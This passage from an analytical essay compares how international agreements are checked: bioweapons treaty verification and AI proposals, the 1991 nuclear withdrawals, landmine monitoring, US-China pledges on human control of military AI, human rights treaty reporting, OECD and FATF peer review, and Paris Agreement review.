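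Rosenberg cites 12 trial visits by other countries, all of which found that visits would increase confidence and that hosts could protect their secrets. The trials are useful evidence about protecting secrets but weak evidence about whether visits would detect cheating, since the hosts were presumably not hiding weapons. The British and American visits to Russia in 1993 and 1994 were a harder test. Inspectors at non-military sites found "substantial infrastructure with no commercial purpose" and links to the armed forces. These findings were enough to justify suspicion and further pressure, which is roughly what defenders of the protocol hoped its visits would achieve, but they did not get inspectors into the military laboratories.

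On this evidence, the protocol would probably have hindered some small programmes and embarrassed some states with large ones. Whether that justified the burden on industry and biodefence is debatable, but the protocol should have been compared with the existing treaty, which had no visits, rather than with perfect detection.

### Half a century of a weak treaty

Almost every state has now joined the Biological Weapons Convention, and no government openly claims a right to biological weapons. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a report on one of the treaty's meetings, calls it an underlying success that the weapons never became as widespread as many people feared, and gives the treaty much of the credit.

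Lewis (2026) offers another explanation in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*. He thinks biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, because they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker. He exaggerates how rarely people have used them, overlooking the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. Still, armies have had good military reasons to avoid these weapons, and it is hard to say how much the treaty added.

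The treaty did not stop every country tempted to develop biological weapons. Leitenberg counts at least half a dozen that had decided to do so by the end of the 1980s. The treaty's more certain achievement was to make such programmes illegitimate. The Soviet Union had to hide its laboratories and lie about them, and after the defections Britain and the United States could demand that Moscow keep its promise. Without the treaty, they could have objected only that the programme was dangerous.

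The parties' annual exchange of information has done less. *BWC confidence building measures* attributes the exchange's small effect to low participation, doubts about whether the reports are complete and accurate, and a lack of people analysing them. Many states also restrict access to their reports.

### The treaty and AI in 2026

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone ...". The proposal was a surprise because the US had resisted binding verification since 2001. Russia called the idea brilliant. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) urged diplomats to treat the speech as a political opening and worry less about the technical details.

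According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, the White House published no plan afterwards, and the American delegation submitted no working paper to that December's meetings in Geneva. The delegation held a lunchtime event, where Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help governments fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification again at the end but didn't connect it to AI.

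The Biological Weapons Convention has a support staff of about three overworked officials, and software that compares a country's declarations with its publications and purchases might notice discrepancies they would miss. But the convention bans work according to its purpose, so the same culture of bacteria can be legal or illegal depending on its intended use. Software can't establish what people intend to do in a laboratory that produces no data, and a government that expects such scrutiny will control what it publishes. Fluegel reports that no expert sees AI closing the verification gap by itself.

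A working group created by the parties in 2022 has been drafting proposals to strengthen the treaty. By February 2026, according to CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026), delegates had agreed that the 2027 review conference should set up another group to study compliance and verification. The United States wanted that group to consider only the ban and the duty to destroy existing stocks. Others wanted it to cover more, including the promise to share biology for peaceful purposes.

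The new group would cost about $600,000 a year, some 30 percent of the treaty's current budget, according to an estimate in CBW Events' *Compliance and verification* (2025). The dispute of 2001 is still open because delegates, according to the same report, accepted that no verification system is perfect but did not say how close to perfect it would have to be.

By the second day of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed on 90.6 percent of the draft report, but their approval of any paragraph lapses if they cannot agree on the whole report. Russia and Iran had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States questioned the references to "legally-binding" measures. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reported that the group then had five negotiating days left. Those days run from 7 to 11 December 2026.

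### Nuclear weapons withdrawn by announcement

The reciprocal nuclear withdrawals of 1991 had even fewer formal arrangements than the biological weapons treaty, because the United States and the Soviet Union signed no treaty and agreed no inspections. On 27 September, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads for its short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev answered on 5 October with similar promises, and Yeltsin added to them in January 1992.

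Bush was in a hurry because thousands of Soviet weapons were in republics that might soon be independent. Negotiating START had taken nine years. He was also ready to withdraw American nuclear shells from West Germany whatever Moscow did, because they had lost most of their purpose once the Warsaw Pact was gone. By mid-1992, the United States had brought its weapons home, and the Soviet tactical weapons were back in Russia.

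The removal of weapons was easier to confirm than their destruction, since the newly independent republics wanted them gone and could see them leave. Warheads were destroyed where outsiders could not see it. Russia never published a full account of how many it had or how many it dismantled, and in 2018 the US government accused it of violating the pledges. Russia is still thought to have between one and two thousand tactical warheads.

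The episode counts against the false-security premise, because both countries were safer with the withdrawals than they would have been waiting for a treaty. But an inspected agreement would have given them a shared count of warheads, which later negotiators could have used as a starting point for further cuts.

### A treaty that campaigners monitor

The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines gives states four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear mined ground, with possible extensions for clearance. Each party reports every year on its stocks, its minefields and its progress. The treaty provides for fact-finding missions but not routine inspections. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of private groups, does much of the checking. Its yearly *Landmine Monitor* compares governments' reports with evidence from researchers, deminers and journalists.

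More than 160 states have joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and they have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. Outside monitoring has also caught violations. Yemen admitted a violation in 2013, after journalists and campaigners documented mines that government forces had laid near the capital in 2011. Mines suit this kind of monitoring because they stay in the ground and injure people whom doctors and reporters can meet. A small secret stock in a warehouse would be much harder to find.

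The treaty's recent trouble has a different cause. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they would leave, and each left after the required six months. They were worried about Russia, which never joined and has used mines on a large scale in Ukraine. Finland had destroyed about a million mines to comply and now wanted the option of having them again.

Finland's case gives some support to the false-security premise, since Finland honestly disarmed while its most likely enemy did not. But Russia's conduct was already known, and inspecting the treaty's members would not have changed it. The five governments also left openly, which gave their neighbours warning. A state that can lawfully leave when its situation gets worse has less reason to cheat, but its promise is also less reliable in an emergency, when others might most want it to hold.

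### Promises about military AI

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They announced no means of checking this, and one is hard to imagine. Proof would require access to nuclear command systems, which are among both countries' most closely guarded secrets. Even with access, inspectors might confirm only that an officer has to press a button, and learn little about whether the officer ever questions the computer's advice.

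Even without checks, the statement can discourage officials and contractors in both countries from proposing an automatic launch system, and it can give diplomats something to ask about. But neither side can learn from it where the other has put AI in its early-warning or targeting systems, which influence the launch decision before a human makes it.

Cheating would do limited harm here. If China secretly automated its launch decisions, the United States would be in more danger, but it would gain little by automating its own, so it would have given up little by promising not to. The argument is weaker for a state that fears an attack could kill its leaders before they respond, because automation might seem to guarantee retaliation. There is also some risk that one side will delay or bluff in a crisis because it wrongly assumes a cautious human is deciding whether the other side launches.

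The understanding that President Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November 2026 is broader and less clear. The day after the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said first that humans would be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" would start without a human (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). These are very different promises, because a commander who launches a thousand drones and lets them choose their own targets would keep the second but might break the first. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

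A commitment by two governments to require human approval for attacks could make a fully automatic attack harder for either to defend in public, and officials could use it as the basis for a written text. But governments would be more tempted to break it than a similar commitment on nuclear launch, because waiting for a human can mean losing a drone fight or a cyber conflict. If one side believed the other had stopped waiting, it would have a strong reason to stop too, and it would have no way to check whether that belief was correct.

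Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, UN talks on autonomous weapons ended with a pledge to develop rules within two years. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, and the pledge leaves open whether the rules will be legally binding. Governments could use the talks to settle what counts as an autonomous weapon, which targets such weapons may never attack, and how armies should test them before use. Armies could then write what was agreed into their own procedures without international inspectors.

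The landmine treaty is only a partial model for a rule requiring human control of drones. Mines, like autonomous drones, strike without anyone deciding whom they hit, and campaigners could record strikes on civilians much as they record mine injuries. But inspectors can recognize a mine by looking at it, whereas they may not be able to tell from a drone's wreck whether a person or a program chose the target, and a software update can turn one kind of drone into the other overnight. Outside monitoring could therefore reveal patterns of harm more easily than breaches of a rule about human control. A rule against attacking certain targets, whoever or whatever selects them, would be easier to monitor.

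## Reporting and peer review in human rights treaties

A rule that keeps people in control of armed drones protects the other side's soldiers, so each government has reason to want its rivals to follow it. A ban on torture mostly protects people from their own government, so if one state tortures its prisoners, no other state gains by torturing its own in reply. Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, contrasts this with trade agreements, where a country can answer a broken promise by breaking its own. She describes the cost of such retaliation in human rights as "low to nonexistent", and thinks countries therefore have little incentive to police one another.

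A government that stops torturing loses nothing when another government continues, so it does not need inspectors abroad to protect itself. The reciprocity premise therefore fails for torture, as does much of the false-security premise.

Someone still has to find out whether a government is torturing prisoners. The government may do so to extract confessions or frighten its opponents, and it controls most of the evidence. Since other states will rarely retaliate, most of the pressure to comply has to come from judges, officials, journalists, voters and prisoners' families inside the country. Reporting and review are meant to give these people information they can use to press the government.

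*The Proof is in the Process* (Creamer and Simmons 2020) describes self-reporting as the most common form of "enforcement" in international law. Governments adopted it most recently in the Council of Europe's convention on AI, but some doubted it from the start. Creamer and Simmons record that during the talks on the 1965 convention against racial discrimination, several countries, including Sweden, the Netherlands and France, thought reports meaningless unless individuals could also complain to an international body. The convention made reports compulsory and let each state decide whether to allow individual complaints.

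### One round of reporting on torture

The Convention against Torture took effect in 1987 and more than 170 states have joined it. It bans torture without exception and requires each state to make torture a crime, investigate allegations and train its police and prison staff. The parties elect a committee of ten independent experts to review how they are doing. A full round is supposed to take four years:

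1. **Report.** The government describes its laws, complaints, prosecutions and prison conditions. Many governments now let the committee send a list of questions first, and their answers serve as the report.
2. **Shadow reports.** Campaign groups, lawyers and national human rights bodies send the committee their own accounts, which often contradict the government's.
3. **Questions.** A government delegation goes to Geneva for a public meeting, usually spread over two days. Committee members put questions on the first day and the delegation answers most of them on the second.
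4. **Recommendations.** The committee publishes its conclusions and picks out a few urgent recommendations for the government to answer within a year.
5. **Follow-up.** A committee member compares the government's answer with information from other sources, and the committee tells the government how far it has complied. The remaining recommendations come up again in the next round.

Suppose a government reports 200 complaints of torture and no convictions, and a local group sends in medical records from one prison that show the same injuries in dozens of inmates. The treaty's committee can ask who investigated the complaints, whether the investigators worked for the prison, and why prosecutors dropped them. It cannot enter the prison or compel anyone to answer. But the government has to say something in public, and the group can take that answer to a newspaper or court in its own country.

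Shadow reports partly solve the problem that nuclear inspectors had in Iraq, where a declaration could be correct and still leave out most of what mattered. They work best in countries where people can safely collect evidence against the state. In the countries where torture is worst, lawyers and campaigners are often in prison, so the committee hears least about those governments.

Some human rights treaties allow inspection. The Convention against Torture lets its committee open a confidential inquiry into signs of systematic torture, with a visit if the government agrees, although states can opt out of this when they join. An optional protocol, in force since 2006, goes much further by letting a team of international experts visit any place where a member state holds people against their will and interview prisoners in private. Each member must also set up a national body to make regular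 visits. About half as many states have joined the protocol as the convention, and the United States has not joined the protocol.

These visits seem to involve a milder transparency-security trade-off than arms inspections, because a visitor to an ordinary police cell learns little that would help a foreign army. Governments still obstruct them. The visiting team cut short its trip to Australia in 2023 after two Australian states refused it access to some facilities. Australia is a democracy that had volunteered for the visits, so better legal rights of access do not guarantee that inspectors get in.

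### States reviewing one another

Independent experts run the Committee against Torture, while in the Universal Periodic Review, which began in 2008, governments question each other. All 193 members of the United Nations are supposed to appear before the Human Rights Council in Geneva every four to five years.

The government under review sends a report, and UN staff prepare one summary of UN findings and another of submissions from civil society. In a session lasting a few hours, the government's delegation presents its record, and other governments comment and make recommendations. So many want to speak that each may get only a minute or two. The government under review decides which recommendations it accepts, and other states can ask about them at the next review.

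The Universal Periodic Review covers all of a state's human rights obligations, including those outside the treaties with their own committees. According to Northeastern University School of Law's *United States Opts Out of Universal Periodic Review* (2025), this makes it especially useful to people whose governments have not joined those treaties. UN figures published in 2024, cited in the same article, show that the number of recommendations almost tripled between the first and third rounds, civil society submissions rose by 58 percent between 2012 and 2022, and states accepted 74 percent of the recommendations they received.

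Acceptance of recommendations is a poor measure of success. A government can accept advice to "continue its efforts" on prison reform, which is the kind friendly governments tend to offer, and refuse recommendations that would require difficult changes. Acceptance is more useful afterwards, when campaigners can remind a minister that the government made the promise publicly at the UN.

### Does joining a treaty change anything?

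Hathaway's study was one of the first large statistical tests of human rights treaties. It covered genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation in 166 countries over nearly forty years. Countries that had ratified the treaties generally had better ratings than those that had not, though the gap could be small. In a later article for general readers, Hathaway wrote that torture practices in countries that had joined the torture convention were, on average, almost indistinguishable from those elsewhere.

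A simple comparison also cannot show whether the treaty caused the difference, because rich, peaceful democracies might ratify treaties and treat people well anyway. Hathaway therefore estimated the rating each country would have had without the treaty, given its wealth, wars, population, level of democracy, previous year's rating and several other factors. She then tested whether the number of years since ratification helped explain the gap between the actual and estimated ratings.

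She reported ten such tests for worldwide treaties and their optional provisions. Only two gave statistically significant results, and in both, ratification was associated with worse practices. The result for the genocide convention appeared only when she controlled for unexplained differences between countries, and the result for the torture convention only when she did not. If no treaty had any effect and the ten tests were independent, chance would produce two or more significant results about 9 percent of the time. The tests overlap, so that figure is only a rough guide. The evidence that worldwide treaties made practices worse is thin, but the lack of any reliable improvement is harder to dismiss.

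The exception was full democracies, where Hathaway found some signs of improvement. Her estimate for the convention on women's political rights implies that 25 years after a full democracy ratified it, the share of men in parliament would be about one percentage point lower than if the country had not ratified, holding the previous year's share constant. The result is statistically strong, but the yearly effect is tiny.

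Hathaway suggests that governments gain from ratifying because others reward them for taking the right position. If nobody checks what they do next, ratification can relieve the pressure for real reform. This is a version of the false-security premise, except that the promise misleads campaigners and foreign donors instead of a military rival. She also points to an International Monetary Fund (IMF) rule against restricting certain foreign payments. Information about compliance with that rule is easy to get, and earlier research had found that committing to it did change behaviour.

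A supporter of strict verification could cite that comparison, but investors also punish countries that break monetary rules, so better information may not explain the whole difference. The ratification figures support that position better. Countries with poor ratings joined the main treaties at high rates, but were much less likely to accept optional provisions that let individuals or other states complain about them. Governments apparently think supervision has disadvantages for them even when it involves no inspectors.

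Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, reached a similar conclusion about ratification but were more hopeful about its side effects. They studied government repression, such as murder, torture, disappearance and long detention without charge, from 1976 to 1999. Over that period, the average state ratified a growing share of the available treaties, and the proportion of states that monitors described as repressive also rose. Guatemala had joined all six of the main treaties by 1992, and abuses there reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995.

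They call their explanation the "paradox of empty promises". Governments often ratify treaties for show, and some become more repressive afterwards because ratification makes them look respectable. But the same treaties make human rights a standard that people expect governments to meet, which campaigners use to press for change. In their statistical results, ratification alone did not improve human rights practices, but the influence of global civil society did. This is consistent with the idea that pressure from people matters more than the formal obligation. The effect of that pressure is difficult to isolate, however, because a government that lets its citizens join international campaigns is probably less repressive to begin with.

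### When monitors look harder

Both studies depend on ratings that researchers derive from the yearly reports of monitors such as Amnesty International and the US State Department. Monitors have become better at finding abuses and now count more kinds of treatment as abuse.

Recorded torture can rise while actual torture falls if monitoring improves. If a country tortures 100 prisoners a year and monitors learn of 30 percent of the cases, they record 30. If ten years later it tortures 80, but monitors have better sources and learn of half, they record 40. If the country joined the torture convention in between, a researcher might conclude that the treaty made things worse, when joining might even have caused the better reporting. Hathaway mentions this possibility herself, along with the possibility that countries with worse practices are more inclined to ratify.

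In *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014), the political scientist Christopher Fariss built a statistical model to correct for changes in the standard behind the yearly ratings. The model combined the ratings with records of large events such as mass killings, which researchers can revise as new evidence appears. In the corrected estimates, human rights practices had improved, and ratifying the torture convention was associated with better practices instead of worse ones.

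Other researchers have replied that the improvement depends heavily on how the model handles data on mass killings, which have become rarer for reasons that may have little to do with everyday police violence. The dispute is unresolved, but it has made the pessimistic results much less secure than they looked in 2005. It also shows the risk of judging a reporting system by the number of problems it records, since a system that works will probably record more of them at first.

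### What reporting does after ratification

Research on treaty ratification can miss the effects of review, because states continue reporting for decades after they ratify. In *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, Creamer and Simmons (2019) compared data on states' reports to the Committee against Torture with the prevalence of torture and inhumane treatment. They found that participation in reporting was associated with less abuse. They argue that reporting gives people inside the country information they can use, and support this explanation with evidence on shadow reports, media coverage and legislative activity about torture.

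The improvement seems to build up over repeated rounds, so a single report may do very little. In their later article, Creamer and Simmons add that states that report do not start out with better human rights records than states that don't. They have also found that repeated reviews were associated with less discrimination against women.

The similar starting point counters the objection that only well-behaved governments report, but it does not fully rule out a coincidence of timing. A new government that wants to reform the police may submit an overdue report and reduce torture in the same year, and its desire for reform would explain both. Creamer and Simmons used several statistical techniques to deal with problems like this, which makes a real effect plausible. But nobody can randomly assign countries to report or not, so some doubt will remain.

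The 2020 article asks how a report could lead to better treatment of prisoners, and documents four mechanisms across treaties, countries and years:

- **Elite socialisation.** Officials who regularly have to explain themselves to experts may come to accept the experts' standards. Some may simply dislike lying to them.
- **Learning and capacity building.** A ministry that must report the number of deaths in custody has to start counting them, and may discover a problem it did not know about.
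- **Domestic mobilisation.** Local groups write shadow reports, journalists cover the hearing in Geneva, and both can use the recommendations to demand action at home.
- **Law development.** The committees' interpretations of a treaty find their way into regional human rights law, where some courts can issue binding judgments.

Creamer and Simmons show that reports have become more thorough and candid over time, that more states can collect and analyse the relevant information, and that more local groups take part. These trends are what one would expect if the four mechanisms worked, but they do not prove that any mechanism reduced torture, because a government could learn to write an excellent report without changing anything else. Creamer and Simmons state explicitly that they do not test the mechanisms causally.

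Creamer and Simmons also describe an American law on minerals from mines controlled by armed groups in the Congo. It required companies to disclose whether they bought such minerals. The first reports were nearly useless because most companies said they could not tell. Yet the requirement pushed some of them to trace their suppliers, and auditors learned to certify mines as free of conflict. A reporting duty can thus lead to the ability to answer a question that nobody could answer at first. But Creamer and Simmons note that domestic reporting systems usually carry some penalty, while international ones rely mostly on persuasion and peer pressure.

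Two of the four mechanisms, domestic mobilisation and law development, depend on institutions that repressive governments try to control. Mobilisation requires a fairly free press and groups that can meet, and law development helps prisoners most where judges can rule against the government. Beth Simmons argued in an earlier book, *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), that treaties help most in countries that are neither stable democracies nor stable dictatorships, where people have serious grievances and some freedom to act on them. In a stable dictatorship, reporting may lead officials to keep better statistics without giving anyone the power to use them. For the worst violators, then, peer review has roughly the same weakness as an arms treaty whose members can detect breaches but do not enforce compliance.

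### Late reports and an empty chair

Reporting also depends on governments submitting reports and on the treaty committees having time to read them. Most states have at least one report overdue to a committee. A UN review that began in 2009 found the committees short of money and facing a backlog, and reforms in 2014 did not solve these problems. More recently, the UN's cash shortage has again cut into the committees' meeting time.

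If every government reported on time, the committees could not review all the reports. The torture convention has more than 170 members, so reporting every four years would produce over 40 reports a year, but the torture committee has usually reviewed fewer than 20. The actual cycle is therefore much longer than the treaty requires, which is a problem if the benefits come from repeated reporting. The slow reviews also give governments an easy excuse for reporting late.

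The Universal Periodic Review had a better attendance record. No state had failed to submit a written report for its own review until August 2025, when the United States announced that it would not take part. A State Department official said that taking part would imply endorsement of the Human Rights Council, which in the official's view had failed to condemn the worst violators. The United States did not attend its review on 7 November 2025. Only Israel had missed a review before, in early 2013, and it attended one later that year (Dawn, *US snubs UN meeting on its rights record*, 2025).

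The council gave the United States another year, until 10 November 2026, but the Americans did not attend. A State Department spokesperson said "we give no credibility to the agency" (ABC News' *The US to become first nation to fully shun a UN Human* (2026)). The council then agreed by consensus to postpone the review again, to January 2027, in a decision about "continued non-cooperation" (Naharnet's *UN body agrees to postpone review of US rights record* (2026)).

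The council could only postpone the review because its procedure requires the country under review to take part. A government can therefore block its own review by not attending. The torture committee can examine a country that has sent no report by using information from other sources. A designer of a new review process could easily copy that rule, although a review of an absent government loses the public answers that make it useful to people in that country.

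In *US skipping mandatory review requires immediate response from UN Human Rights Council* (2026), the campaign group ISHR asks the council to place the United States under tighter scrutiny. The American Civil Liberties Union and its allies want the UN's human rights chief to report on the country early next year. Neither step would force the United States to attend the review. Critics stress the danger that other governments, many of which dislike being questioned, will follow the example of such a powerful country. Israel's absence in 2013 did not start a trend, but Israel came back within a year.

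American groups still held events in Geneva in November 2025 to present evidence about prisons, policing and deportations, but they got no public answers from the government and no new promises to hold it to. The US boycott of its review is strong evidence that peer pressure alone cannot constrain a great power that has decided to ignore it. It is weaker evidence about ordinary states, since all 193 UN members had been through at least three reviews before 2025, even though the only penalty for refusing was embarrassment.

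### Peer review that costs money

Some peer reviews are backed by reciprocity as well as the threat of embarrassment. Since 1999 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, has reviewed how countries carry out its convention against bribing foreign officials. Reciprocity does apply to bribery, because a company that pays no bribes can lose contracts to foreign competitors that pay them. The United States had banned bribing foreign officials on its own in 1977 and wanted its rivals to accept the same restraint.

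Two member countries lead each OECD anti-bribery review. Their experts study the law, then visit the country to question prosecutors, tax officials, companies, lawyers and journalists. The reviewed government can comment on the report but cannot veto it, and the OECD publishes the result. If the government does not act, the OECD can send a senior delegation, issue a public warning or repeat the visit. The visits establish whether anyone in the country is looking for bribes. This is much easier than finding the secret bribes themselves, which would be more like an arms inspector's search for a missile.

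Britain is the best-known case of peer review under the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention. In 2006 it dropped an investigation into BAE Systems' arms sales to Saudi Arabia, citing national security. The other members objected, carried out an extra review and warned in 2008 that foreign partners might start treating British companies as a higher risk. Parliament passed a much stricter bribery law in 2010. Campaigners, British law reformers and an American case against BAE also added to the pressure for a new law, so the review was probably one of several causes. Peer review also has limited influence on enforcement, since many members with adequate laws still prosecute few cases. In February 2025 President Trump paused enforcement of the American foreign bribery law for several months.

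Poor reviews by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) carry a larger penalty. The G7 countries founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and its standards now also cover the financing of terrorism. The FATF and its regional partners review more than 200 countries and territories. Assessors from other countries check a country's laws, visit for about two weeks, and grade both the laws and how well they work. Countries that have serious weaknesses but agree to fix them go on a public "grey list". A few others, such as North Korea and Iran, are on a "black list".

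The FATF cannot fine anyone. In *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022), the political scientist Julia Morse argues that banks and investors penalize listed countries instead. A bank that handles money for terrorists can face huge fines in New York or London, so it treats a country's listing as a warning and may ask clients there for more documents, charge them more or drop them. Businesses in the listed country then press their government to get it off the list. Morse finds that listed countries were quicker to adopt laws that met the FATF's standard on terrorist financing.

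*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF study by Kida and Paetzold (2021), estimated that being put on the gray list reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 percent of its national income. The true effect may be smaller, because listed countries tend to have other problems that deter investors, and the study adjusts for many of these but not all. Governments act as if the list matters. Pakistan, which was on it from 2018 to 2022, completed 34 separate actions to get off.

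Iklé worried that governments would detect a violation and then find reasons not to respond. The FATF partly avoids this problem because thousands of banks respond separately, each to protect itself, and no government has to organise sanctions. This arrangement would be hard to reproduce for torture, because a bank that lends to a country with brutal prisons does not normally risk a fine for it and so has little reason to read the torture committee's recommendations.

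A penalty also encourages governments to focus on whatever the reviewers measure. Some governments have passed broad laws on terrorist financing to satisfy the FATF and then used them against charities and critics. Countries don't face the penalty equally, either. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States its lowest grade for transparency about who really owns companies, but it has never put the country on the grey list. Even if it had, banks could hardly have cut their ties with the American financial system.

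## National pledges and review in the climate regime

A government that cuts emissions pays for a benefit that goes mostly to other countries, whereas one that stops torturing prisoners gives up nothing to its neighbours. Suppose cutting a tonne of carbon dioxide costs a country $50 and prevents $100 of damage worldwide, 5 percent of it in that country. The country pays $50 to save itself $5. If 20 such countries each cut a tonne, each pays $50 and saves $100. Every country therefore wants the others to cut, but does best by not cutting its own emissions.

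The reciprocity premise therefore holds much better for climate than for torture. The temptation premise also holds, except that a state doesn't need to cheat in secret, because it can set an easy target, openly miss a hard one, or leave the agreement. Some emissions cuts also save money, for example when a solar farm is cheaper to build than a coal plant, so free-riding is a problem only for the other cuts.

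The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set negotiated, binding targets for rich countries and a penalty for missing them. The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced that approach with pledge and review, in which each state sets its own target and has its progress reviewed through an agreed process.

### What the Paris Agreement requires

Article 4 of the Paris Agreement requires each party to prepare and maintain a national target, called a nationally determined contribution, and to submit a new one every five years. Each party chooses the size of its target and which gases and industries it covers. It must take domestic measures aimed at reaching the target, but is not required to reach it.

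Negotiators chose the verbs in the Paris Agreement carefully. In the last hours of the conference, American lawyers noticed that a sentence about rich countries' targets used "shall" where they expected "should". A binding duty to cut emissions might have needed the approval of the US Senate, which would almost certainly have refused. An official read out the change to "should" as a technical correction, and the conference adopted the text.

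Under Article 13, which covers transparency, each party must report its emissions and its progress towards its target every two years. Parties mostly calculate their emissions instead of measuring them. If power stations burn 10 million tonnes of coal and each tonne gives off about 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the party reports 24 million tonnes. Experts from other countries then check whether the report follows the agreed methods and is complete, and other governments question the party in a public session. The experts are not allowed to judge whether the target is ambitious enough. EnviroNews Nigeria describes the principles of the system as "facilitative, non-intrusive and respectful of national sovereignty".

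Under Article 14 of the Paris Agreement, governments take stock of their collective progress every five years. The first stocktake ended in 2023, and the second is due to finish in 2028. Governments are supposed to use the result when they set their next targets. Because the stocktake covers only collective progress, it does not single out any country for doing too little.

Article 15 of the Paris Agreement sets up a compliance committee of 12 experts, which must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". The committee can open a case on its own initiative if a party has no target, has not sent a mandatory report, has skipped the questioning by other governments or, if it is a rich country, has not reported on the climate finance it plans to provide. With the party's consent, it can also look into serious and persistent faults in the party's reports. It then writes to the party to ask what went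 wrong and offers advice. Missing a target is not grounds for a case. A state that makes some effort and honestly reports that it achieved half of its target is not in breach, although it would be if it sent no report.

### Who met the deadlines

New targets were due on 10 February 2025. According to the *Annual report of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2025), published by the UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC), 171 of the 195 parties had still submitted nothing by early April and another six had submitted late, so only 18 were on time. By July 2026, 149 parties had submitted new targets, according to UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026). A draft decision from that November's climate conference, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), puts the number at 167 as of 18 November, which left 27 parties without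 new targets 21 months after the deadline.

States did better with their first transparency reports, which were due on 31 December 2024. *A First Look at Biennial Transparency Reports Under the Paris Agreement* counts 86 submitted on time, and UNFCCC's *Message to Parties and observers Q4 Update* (2025) counts 88. The poorest countries and small island states may choose when to report. Of the roughly 120 parties bound by the deadline, about 60 percent met it, according to the committee's figures. By November 2026, 140 parties had reported and experts had reviewed 112 of their reports. The second round is due on 31 December 2026, according to UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports*.

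The reports also lag behind events. Those submitted by April 2025 contained data only up to 2022, according to the UNFCCC's *2025 Synthesis Report of Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025).

In 2025 the committee opened 208 cases, 171 about targets and 37 about reports. By July, only 23 of the parties without targets had replied to its letter. A year later, twelve parties had ignored repeated enquiries, and the committee responded by inviting them to its next meeting (Changemakr's *Quarter of countries still missing UN climate plans 18 months after deadline* (2026)). About 59 cases were still pending in August 2026, according to C2ES, an American think tank.

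Most of the late parties eventually submitted targets, though it is hard to say how much the letters helped. Seventy-five targets arrived between early October 2025 and the committee's meeting in March 2026. The annual climate conference fell in that period, and the prospect of attending without a target may have put more pressure on ministers than the letters did.

### How much credit the treaty deserves

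The draft decision of November 2026 states that the Paris Agreement is working. It says that some projections before the treaty showed warming of more than 4°C, and that warming would be about 2.6°C if governments carry out all their plans. Stiell (2026), the head of the UN climate secretariat, goes further in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* and attributes the difference to cooperation under the UN.

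This comparison sets a projection with little climate policy against one in which every government keeps its pledges. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates outcomes both under present policies and if governments met their targets. The figures below come from UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), which also gives the previous year's figures, and from two accounts of the 2026 edition, Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) and Muser Press' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026).

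| UNEP report | Warming this century under current policies | Warming if governments meet their targets |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

Changes in method account for 0.1°C of the improvement between 2024 and 2025. The rise in the last column is probably due, at least in part, to the loss of the American targets.

Climate Action Tracker, an independent group, reaches a similar answer. Its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7°C of warming under current policies, down from about 3.6°C in its late 2015 estimate, a like-for-like improvement of roughly 0.9°C since Paris. Nearly all of this large improvement came before 2021, and the group finds that progress has stalled in the five years since, during which governments completed the first stocktake and set a new round of targets. The International Energy Agency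 likewise concludes, in *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions*, that the new targets would not cut emissions any faster each year than the old ones. If repeated review were pushing governments to do more, the effect should have shown up by now.

The earlier improvement has several possible causes. Solar and wind power grew faster than the most optimistic forecasts, as UNEP's 2026 report notes. German subsidies and Chinese factories had started to drive down the price of solar panels well before 2015. Growth in total emissions slowed from 1.7 percent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 percent since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). The timing is consistent with the treaty having slowed emissions, but China's coal boom had already faded by then, and the pandemic later cut emissions for a while.

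The baseline is uncertain too. Projections made before the Paris Agreement had global emissions rising by 20 to 48 percent by 2035 (GreentechLead's *UNFCCC report shows global emissions could fall 12% by 2035*). Using the top of that range makes the effect of the treaty, or of anything else that happened after 2015, look large.

The treaty may still have helped. UNEP finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, and some governments might not have adopted those policies without a target to meet. Investors may also have built more solar panel factories because nearly 200 governments had said they would want the panels. But researchers cannot compare members with similar countries that stayed out, because almost every country joined.

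### The United States leaves again

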